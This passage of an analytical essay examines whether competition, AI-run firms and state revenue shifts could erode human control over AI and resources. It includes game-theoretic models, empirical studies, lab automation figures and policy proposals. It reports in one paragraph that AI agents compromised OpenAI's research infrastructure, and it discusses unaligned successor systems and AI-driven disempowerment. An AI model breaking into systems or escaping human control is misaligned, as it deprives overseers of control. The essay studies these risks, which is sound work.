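A defender of the paper proposed a model with two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B, that both start with their humans in charge. A's humans ask their AI system to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. B's humans ask for the same, but with the check that they must be sure to stay in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicted that A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

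The argument that a human check can put a team at a disadvantage is hard to fault as far as it goes. The best plan that includes the check can never beat the best plan overall, so a team that keeps it can at most match one that doesn't. If only the stronger team survives, even a tiny disadvantage would eliminate the team with the check.

Ryan Greenblatt saw no reason for the model to assume that only one team survives. He preferred to ask how much power B loses relative to A, and whether it keeps losing more. He also thought B's humans should instead ask their AI system to maximize the humans' expected power. An aligned AI system could then earn, build and bargain exactly as A's does, while deferring to its humans on what to do with the resources in the long run. It would also have to keep them alive, which Greenblatt expected to take a tiny fraction of the total resources. B would then win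 almost half the time.

This reply works only if B's humans give up most of what people usually mean by a human check. They no longer approve anything from week to week. They hand nearly all effective control to the AI system until the contest ends, and rely on it to hand that control back. This works out well for them if the system is aligned, but if it isn't, they find out too late to do anything about it.

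Greenblatt therefore also worked through the case where nobody has solved alignment yet. He assumed that B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3 months, so B starts with a 1/2 chance of being ahead. B then spends one month on safety work that A skips. B now stays ahead only if its original lead was more than a month, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month's work has a 50% chance of solving alignment, B wins with its humans in charge with probability

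$$\frac{2}{6}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{6}$$

That is a third of what B could expect if alignment had taken no effort. A longer delay would not necessarily help. If a second month halved the remaining chance of failure, B would solve alignment 75% of the time but stay ahead only 1/6 of the time, and its chance of doing both would fall to 1/8.

B's humans lose five times out of six, which is not reassuring. Greenblatt argued that they lose either because B failed to align its AI system or because the people at A did not care about keeping control, and he counted neither as gradual disempowerment. If the people at A did care, the two teams could in principle agree to slow down together.

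### A cost paid once or every year

Greenblatt identified the main disagreement. He expected a safety-minded team to need extra resources only once, after which its AI systems would help keep their successors aligned. The model's defender expected the need to recur, because people would still have to spend heavily on assurance that a system was aligned, even if it was. On this view, those willing to skip the assurance would keep increasing their advantage.

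The defender imagined an intent-aligned AI system that offers to build its owner a successor. The successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned, but if it is, the owner will win, so the owner accepts. Accepting once reduces the owner's chances by a tenth, which fits Greenblatt's picture of a single loss. But if every generation brings the same offer, and the risks are independent, the chance that all the successors are aligned falls below half after seven generations.

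How much the difference matters depends on growth. If A grows at rate $r$ a year and B at $r-g$, B's size relative to A after $t$ years is

$$\frac{B}{A}=e^{-gt}$$

If those who keep a human check grow more slowly than their competitors, with a constant gap of $g$ between their annual growth rates, the ratio of their resources to their competitors' halves every $\ln 2/g$ years. That is about 35 years for a gap of 2 percentage points and 3.5 years for a gap of 20. A one-time loss lowers the ratio once but doesn't make it keep falling.

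| B's disadvantage | B relative to A after 10 years | After 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-time loss of 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 points slower growth | 82% | 50% |
| 20 points slower growth | 14% | 0.1% |

If a human check delays a team repeatedly, the team keeps falling further behind. Suppose teams A and B would otherwise both grow by 30% a year, but B's check adds a month to every year's worth of progress. B would fall to half of A's size in about 34 years. If both would otherwise grow tenfold a year, the same delay would halve B's relative size in about four years. So a check that a team could tolerate in today's economy could be ruinous in a much faster-growing one.

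Not every annual expense has this effect, however. Suppose A and B start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year, but B spends a fixed sum on oversight each year, equal to 2% of its starting wealth. B's wealth as a share of A's then falls towards 80%, but no further. A fixed expense in a growing business therefore has the same long-run effect as a one-time loss. B keeps shrinking relative to A only if the expense grows along with the business.

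When a company grows tenfold, the cost of a seven-person board stays much the same, but the cost of having someone read every tenth order also grows tenfold. Falling AI prices make such review a larger share of total costs. If a person's review costs $2, it makes up 17% of the total when the AI system's work costs $10, and 95% when that work costs 10 cents. To bring the share back down to 17%, a firm would have to review only one decision in a hundred. Owners can usually keep the cost of review fixed as the company grows by checking a smaller share of decisions, but they would then take longer to catch errors, as the sampling calculation showed.

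The cost of supporting people works the same way. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of world output. Another participant replied that living as comfortably as today would take nearly all of today's output. But if output grew a hundredfold, today's standard of living would also cost only about 1% of it. The cost becomes dangerous mainly if it must be paid before most of the growth has happened, or if people expect their living standards to keep pace with the economy.

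### Copying the rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) stated an earlier version of Greenblatt's claim that B can do whatever A does, as an assumption that other arguments about AI could use. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence includes money, computing power and anything else its holder can later use for almost any purpose. If unaligned AI systems control 1% of resources and humans the other 99%, humans should then end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

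The assumption can fail in several ways, and some of them are familiar from the earlier sections:

- Developers may find it easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, such as clicks or profits, than for what people really want.
- Humans need to stay alive and avoid manipulation while they decide what they want, whereas an AI system that wants only one simple thing has no such worries.
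- A group that doesn't mind destroying things can extract concessions by threatening to.
- People also care about things other than future influence, such as a pleasant life now.

In the comments on Christiano's essay, the AI safety writer Wei Dai also objected that an AI system that respects its user's wishes will go along with the user's mistakes, and that a user cannot copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano replied that the user need not understand the strategy. They could instruct the AI to make money and then make sure that they remain in control of the company and its profits. He was more worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

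Another comment used a small game to show that copying can fail even when both sides have the same options and make no mistakes. Player A gets 3 points for winning, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 for winning and 0 otherwise. Each player in turn may press a button that gives them a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. A goes first and may also wait or surrender. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

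If A waits, B will press the button, because $0.6\times3=1.8$ points is better than the 1.5 that B expects from waiting. A therefore expects only $0.6\times2=1.2$ points from waiting, and 1.8 from pressing first. Surrendering guarantees A 2 points, so A surrenders. A careful company might give way to a reckless rival for the same reason, if it thought a race could end in disaster for everyone and the rival's victory would be tolerable.

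Carlsmith's example of a rival that nobody could profitably copy is a "locust", an agent that values only growing and using up resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which makes no sense to anyone who had other uses for the galaxy. Two ordinary rivals could agree not to waste resources in a race, but a locust has no reason to agree because it values using them up.

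People can also fall behind on a smaller scale by saving less than others. If a family spends 2% of its wealth each year on things it enjoys, its wealth grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than that of an investor who earns the same return and reinvests everything. After 35 years, the family's wealth relative to the investor's has fallen by about half, although neither has paid anything for oversight. In Christiano's model, people keep their share of wealth only if they save as much as everyone else, and this condition would remain even if AI systems were perfectly aligned.

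### Why dropping the check may not pay

Firms with a disadvantage survive more easily in real markets than in the two-team model. Syverson (2011), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. If a 2% disadvantage were enough to put a plant out of business, most of those plants would have closed. The less productive ones survive because of local customers, reputation, switching costs and the time it takes competitors to expand. AI systems might weaken some of these protections, especially by making expansion faster, but a firm does not have to match its best competitor to stay in business.

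A firm without human checks also takes more risks. If firms that drop their checks grow 2 percentage points a year faster than careful ones, but 3% of them are destroyed each year by disasters they cause, about a third survive after 35 years. Each survivor is twice as large as a careful firm that started at the same size, but the group is only about 70% as large as an initially equal group of careful firms. If disasters destroy only 1% a year, the group without checks ends up about 40% larger. A group that drops its checks therefore comes out ahead roughly when the extra growth exceeds the extra failure rate. This calculation assumes that each disaster harms only the firm that caused it.

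Self-driving taxis show that such disasters can decide which company wins. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following year, after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo, its main rival, kept its permits and expanded. But regulators saw that accident within days. If a company dropped the human check on its purchasing system and the system slowly came to favour the wrong suppliers, the company would have no comparable reason to regret its decision.

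Grace expected firms to keep people in some jobs because firms could not verify AI systems' goals. She also doubted that AI systems have unlimited room for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and forks are already about as good as they need to be. For tasks like these, a better machine could add little, so a person checking the work does not hold much back.

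Her examples of tasks with plenty of headroom are less comforting, because they include contests such as advertising, share trading and lawsuits, where success depends on beating somebody. If both sides in a lawsuit use much better AI systems, the average result may hardly change, but a side that refuses to use them would probably lose. Limited headroom therefore gives more protection to people who make things than to people who compete for a fixed prize, and rival firms usually do both.

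Grace compares AI agents with people who have AI tools. The smaller the gap between the two, the weaker the competitive pressure to remove people, and the more easily subsidies or taxes could offset it. One reader objected that if an AI system is better than a human, two AI systems should be better than a human with an AI system. The objection holds if the two systems have different weaknesses, but it is weaker if they share them, as the two agents running Anthropic's shop did.

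### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform work as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared AI to electricity in factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and left the rest of the factory unchanged, which brought little benefit. It took 40 years to work out how to arrange a factory around small motors and assembly lines, and to change training, hiring and labour law to match.

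Narayanan also argued that AI agents have become much more capable without becoming much more dependable. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most benchmarks give the same score to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and an agent that has a 30% chance of failing any task. A firm can hand over the tasks that the first agent always completes and keep the rest, but somebody has to check everything the second agent does.

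He thinks that, for now, an agent can do only two of these three things: handle many kinds of task, work where mistakes are serious, and work without a person. Firms that rushed to automate have run into costs and sometimes legal liability, for instance after an agent deleted live data. On this view, a firm that drops the human check has less to sell, because the check is part of what makes the product usable.

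Narayanan's account of software work implies a limit on what firms gain by removing people. Programmers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then answer for the result by testing, integrating and maintaining it. Writing and debugging were only about a third of the work, so if AI did them instantly, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast. To gain much more, a firm would have to speed up or remove the people who decide what to build and those who answer for the result, and he sees no sign that AI is shrinking either part.

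Slow adoption by the average firm offers less protection than it seems to, because the argument from competition concerns firms that adopt quickly. Andon Market, for example, had no existing operations to reorganise. The share of Claude Code users who let the agent act without asking also grew within months, well before any reorganisation by their employers. Adoption over decades would give people time to respond, but it would not by itself change the outcome of the competition. Narayanan considers it dystopian for an AI system to own and run a company, even if the system is aligned. He expects that markets alone will not prevent such companies and that policy and politics will be needed.

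### What a check costs when researchers measure it

A human check doesn't reduce performance as long as the person improves the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI system, but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system outperformed the people.

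In one of the experiments, people sorted pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, software 73%, and the two together 90%, so removing the people would have lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, software 73%, and the two together 69%, so removing the people would have raised accuracy by four points.

The AI systems in those experiments are long out of date, so the average is now mostly of historical interest. But the pattern appeared again in a trial with a chatbot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, about the same as the 74% of doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. In a later trial on treatment decisions (2025), doctors with GPT-4 did about as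 well as GPT-4 alone, and both did better than doctors without it. The human check therefore seemed to lower scores by about 16 points in the first trial and by almost nothing in the second.

Comparisons like these overstate how well the AI system works alone, because a person has already examined the patient and written up the relevant facts. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 members of the public used chatbots to assess medical scenarios. When the chatbots were given the full text themselves, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, partly because they didn't give the chatbots important details. A firm that removed its staff would also have to replace the work they do before the AI system starts.

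The disadvantage of keeping a human check also depends on how often the person overrules the system. If an AI system is right 92% of the time and a doctor 74%, replacing a random tenth of the system's answers with the doctor's lowers overall accuracy only to about 90%. If the doctor overrules the system mainly where it is wrong, accuracy rises. A veto that people seldom use is therefore much less of a disadvantage than a rule that they must make every decision, though a person who almost never uses a veto may lose the ability to use it well.

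### People in the leading AI laboratories

AI companies are a good place to look for pressure to remove people, since they have the best systems and compete fiercely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports uneven results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

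Longer tasks needed more human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in earlier results from January to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A laboratory that removed its researchers in October would have lost most of the work on these tasks, so keeping researchers is currently a competitive advantage.

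That advantage may not last long. Agents' odds of completing two-to-four-hour tasks without help almost tripled in seven months. At the same pace, they would complete about 71% of such tasks by May 2027 and 87% by December 2027. This is a crude extrapolation from two estimates, and researchers will probably start giving agents harder tasks as they improve. People may also remain useful for choosing which tasks to attempt long after they stop being useful in carrying them out.

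Google DeepMind's figures suggest that humans remain more involved there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an October estimate that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because the other company counts tasks that agents finished, while Google counts changes that people had some part in. Describing a bug in one sentence and rewriting half the solution would both seem to count as steering or contributing, so the 88% shows that people are still involved but not how much they decide.

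Wages are a smaller obstacle to keeping people than one might expect. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day, an assumed figure, that is about 63% of the combined cost in the median case and 15% in the extreme one. In the extreme case, a laboratory would save little by dismissing the researcher, but it could lose a lot whenever the agents had to wait for the researcher's answer.

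OpenAI accepted a much longer wait in 2026. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that some training soon resumed under tighter security, but that reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release stayed paused for two weeks. If this happened only once, it would be a one-time delay of the kind Greenblatt had in mind. If the company had to do the same for three new models a year, this training would be paused for more than a tenth of the year, and a rival that carried on would gain on it every year. OpenAI had a selfish reason to stop, because the agents had broken into its own systems, so the pause is weaker evidence about what a laboratory would do if the danger fell mainly on other people.

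## The state: whether governments would still protect human claims

If the law makes every firm pay for human checks on AI decisions, no firm loses ground to its rivals by doing so. More basically, owners need the state to enforce their property titles. Russia's new government refused to do this for landlords in 1917. So it matters why governments protect people's claims, and whether governments would still have that reason if they no longer needed most people's work.

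### Explicit and implicit influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence that people have over states and economies. People exert explicit influence on purpose, for instance by voting, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from being needed. A government that depends on its people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if it never holds an election.

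Suppose a government wants to close half of the country's schools. Parents can vote it out, which is explicit influence. Employers will also complain that they'll soon run out of skilled workers, and the finance ministry will expect less tax revenue. A dictator would hear those last two objections too. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for an educated population did a lot to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within about two generations.

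Governments also need people to use force for them. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commanders refused and the coup collapsed within days. An army of machines might not refuse. Developers could train AI systems to reject unlawful orders, but this check on the government would depend on the supplier, and a government can replace a supplier much more easily than an army. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

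But being needed has often done little to protect people. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, and the Gulf monarchies depend on foreign workers who cannot vote and can be deported. Being needed seems to give people influence only when they can withhold what they provide. Pensioners, by contrast, do little paid work, yet most democracies protect them well, largely because they vote in large numbers. This is evidence against the suggestion that implicit influence may matter more than elections, but it isn't decisive, because pensioners have working children and nearly every worker expects to retire, so workers also have reasons to protect them.

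### The feared loop

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence over the economy to cause a loss of influence over the state, and the other way round. The process would run roughly like this:

1. AI systems take over work, and wages fall as a share of all income.
2. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits instead of wages.
3. Citizens lose leverage, because the state no longer needs their taxes, work or military service.
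4. Companies that have grown rich from AI shape laws and public opinion.
5. The new laws and attitudes make it easier to replace people, and wages fall further.

Step 1 assumes AI can do nearly all paid work, including any new jobs it creates. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to other tasks.

Step 2 mostly follows from step 1, as long as governments can collect the tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour. If capital, including AI systems, receives a share $\alpha$ of all income, then

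$$\max\ \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}}=\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable labour income shrinks when the tax on it rises. Take $\varepsilon=0.5$ for illustration. When workers receive 60% of income, the maximum is 46% of GDP. When they receive 10%, it is under 10%. Governments in rich countries collect about a third of GDP in taxes, so they would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

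Step 3 assumes that citizens' leverage came mainly from being needed, and that votes, courts and habit alone would not preserve it. Step 4 assumes that money buys policy and that AI companies want roughly the same policies. Step 5 assumes that voters won't reverse the laws while they still can.

Steps 2 and 4 partly conflict. Companies powerful enough to write the laws would presumably cut their own taxes first, and then the state could not fund itself by taxing their profits. Irwin and colleagues expect multinational AI companies to move profits to low-tax countries, which would leave governments short of money. Unlike a rich government that can ignore its citizens, a government with no money might want to protect people's claims but be unable to pay the courts and police to do it.

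Culture is also part of this loop, by which Kulveit and colleagues mean beliefs and customs as well as art and media. People vote according to their beliefs, and AI systems increasingly write, select and summarise what people read. In the past, a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community, but AI systems could keep spreading such a belief even if no human still held it.

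Using one of these systems to repair another can make things worse. A government that pays everyone an income out of AI profits makes up for lost wages, but gains power over people who depend on the payment. If a government polices AI-written propaganda, it gains power over what people may say. Giving voters more direct control of the state would help only as long as nobody was manipulating them.

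One of the paper's examples is the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape policy and attitudes. But this eventually reversed. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% now, after the government publicised the evidence of harm, smokers and states sued, and legislatures taxed and restricted cigarettes. The reversal took half a century and came too late for millions of people. It also depended on doctors, judges and voters whom the industry could not replace.

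### States that live on oil and minerals

Political scientists have for decades studied something close to steps 2 and 3 in rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil, gas or minerals and so depend less on taxing their people. Many Gulf citizens live comfortably on public-sector jobs, subsidies and free services, but they have little say in government. Kuwaitis, for example, pay no personal income tax, and in May 2024 their emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to write that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The situation of Gulf citizens is much closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

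In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's dependence on oil exports predicted how democratic it was five years later, allowing for income, religion and its earlier level of democracy. On a democracy scale from 0 to 10, a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Other minerals had a similar effect. Ross found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money tax little and spend generously, they can afford more repression, and fewer of their people move into the kinds of education and work that tend to produce demands for democracy.

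Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that in such comparisons, a weak economy can look like a harmful oil industry. A country that earns $10 billion from oil gets a third of its income from oil if it earns $20 billion from everything else, but only 2% if it earns $490 billion from everything else. If bad government keeps the rest of the economy small, oil dependence and dictatorship will occur together even if oil does no political harm. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed 168 countries over time, some of them from 1800 to 2006, and asked whether they became less democratic as their resource income grew. Generally they did not, and many of the tests suggested that resource income had helped democracy.

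Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that two centuries was too long to treat as one period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's own data, allowing oil's effect to change around that time, and found that oil held back democracy in the later period.

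Two other studies avoid the problem of the weak economy. Kevin Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, used oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than on government. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after 30 years than its earlier trend implied. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei (2016) looked at changes in the world price of each country's main export commodity. Windfalls made some autocracies more autocratic but had no detectable effect on democracies.

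Government income from natural resources probably helps autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. The obvious counterexample is Venezuela, which held competitive elections for four decades and then became a dictatorship under leaders who had enormous oil revenues. Botswana, which relies on diamond income, has held regular elections since 1966. In 2024, during a slump in diamond sales, its ruling party lost for the first time and left office peacefully.

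Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not harm. It was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It saves its oil revenue in a fund now worth around $2 trillion, and each year the government may spend only about the fund's expected return. However, taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most of the budget, so the state has never stopped depending on its taxpayers.

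Every other oil state, however rich, has also needed officials, police and soldiers, because oil can't replace them. The record may therefore understate what would happen if AI supplied both the money and the staff. Oil's history also suggests that it matters who collects the profits. Most AI profits go to companies today, as most oil profits did before the 1970s, so the danger that Ross describes would grow as governments took a larger share.

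### Where the first steps stand

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half. Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share that stayed at around 60% for over a century, but their measure also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so the difference between the two figures does not show that labour's share fell.

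The employee share has mostly been declining since about 2000, long before AI could do much office work. Economists have blamed causes including foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing market power of large companies. AI may well have contributed in 2026 by raising profits, even if it had not yet replaced many workers, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell how much. Even if the share fell by half a percentage point every year, it would take almost 80 years to reach 10%.

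Step 2 has barely begun. Personal income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, and corporate income tax about 9%.

AI companies have started to spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections. But AI companies do not all want the same laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums are modest next to the roughly $16 billion that all sides spent on the 2024 federal elections, though $10 million can matter a great deal in a single congressional primary.

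The industry has lost some important votes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had wanted the ban. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026) describes a continuing debate in Washington over whether federal law should override the states, which have done most of the regulating so far.

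Most Americans want AI to be regulated. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Pew found in the same year that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. But these surveys don't show how many people would change their vote over AI.

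### Laws that require human oversight

The most direct way to keep a human check on AI decisions is to require it by law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or decide who gets benefits. Developers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone does little to reduce it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

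Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards were not ready, but it also presented the delay as part of a drive to make European business more competitive.

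The EU's AI Act does not cover many of the decisions that matter for control over resources. If Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Market, worked in the EU, the human oversight rules in Article 14 would cover its hiring but not how many candles it orders or where it invests the profits. The EU wrote the law to protect individuals from unfair or unsafe decisions, and a company's choice of supplier rarely harms anyone's rights.

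European law sometimes treats a decision as automated even when a human formally signs off on it. Since 2018 EU data protection law has restricted decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a credit agency that calculated scores for banks. It held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, even though the bank formally decides. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court based its ruling on real rather than formal authority.

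Kulveit and colleagues consider oversight laws and limits on AI ownership mostly stopgaps. The more such a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. Breaking the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that expects a one-in-five chance of paying the full fine faces an expected cost of 0.6% of turnover, so it profits by ignoring any check that costs more than that. And if only some countries keep costly checks, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least control.

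### Requests for a slower pace

Some of the strongest recent calls for limits have come from inside AI companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and SmarterX later put the number above 1,300. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a slowdown now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

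Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the companies' position resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are ten developers. Each one that refuses to slow down gains 1 unit but adds a risk that reduces every developer's payoff, including its own, by 0.3. Refusing therefore leaves a developer 0.7 better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten refuse, each gains 1 and loses 3. They would all be better off under a rule that bound every developer, but none benefits from slowing down alone.

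In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

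*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators access to their laboratories. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could block training runs or releases. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

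Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the waiting rule on its own. Lotz reports that whenever a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to research better ones, and that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic waits alone, it loses time with each such model, and three a year would add up to six weeks. A law would impose the same wait on its American rivals, so they would no longer gain on it by not waiting, but they could all still lose ground to developers in other countries.

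The plan had a mixed reception. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response outside Anthropic as chilly. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He had made the same charge in August, according to Fortune (2026). According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models cannot.

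The arithmetic partly supports him. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but takes half the revenue of one with $10 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also says that the people with the most money and computing power are lobbying hardest for regulation. But lawmakers can exempt small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Exemptions have a drawback, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. A rule can help the big companies and still be worth having, so their support is weak evidence about whether it would work.

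OpenAI, which itself sells AI systems, published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. In a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote, it warns that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim, that aligning each AI system with its makers' intentions is not enough.

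Slowing AI down would mainly give people time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that AI moves much faster than political institutions, and delaying each model by 60 to 90 days would narrow that gap a little. The delay would not by itself stop wages from falling or change where a government gets its revenue.

### Taxes on AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to address the revenue problem. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and providers often charge by the token. The tax would add a percentage to that price. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the government gets 10 cents.

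One reason for such a tax is that most countries tax wages more heavily than capital. A company that replaces an employee with an AI system usually stops paying payroll tax on that job, so the tax system favours the replacement even when the AI system is no better. Earlier proposals for a "robot tax" were meant to correct this, for instance by taxing companies that lay off workers because of automation, but it is hard to prove why somebody lost a job. Tokens are easier to count, and countries could tax them where customers use them, so even a country with no AI companies would get revenue.

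Cloud computing companies, which run the models on their machines, would first try to verify the reported number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's internal workings. A business that ran a model on its own computers could escape this system, and Irwin and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem.

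They would tax only final consumption, such as a teenager's homework question, so that the tax does not discourage companies from developing and investing in AI. Businesses would not pay for AI used in their own operations, even though that is where AI systems replace most workers. A firm that replaced its whole purchasing department with AI might pay nothing. The tax would also raise little at first. If consumers and businesses spent $100 billion on tokens and all of it were taxable, a 10% rate would raise $10 billion, or about 0.2% of US federal revenue.

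A token tax that did raise a lot of money would make the government depend on AI, which is step 2 of the loop. The experience of oil states suggests that this dependence is safer if the government can't spend the money freely. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who cut it have faced angry voters. Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. That timing seems right, because people can more easily demand a permanent claim on AI income while the state still needs them.

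### Noticing a problem and failing to act together

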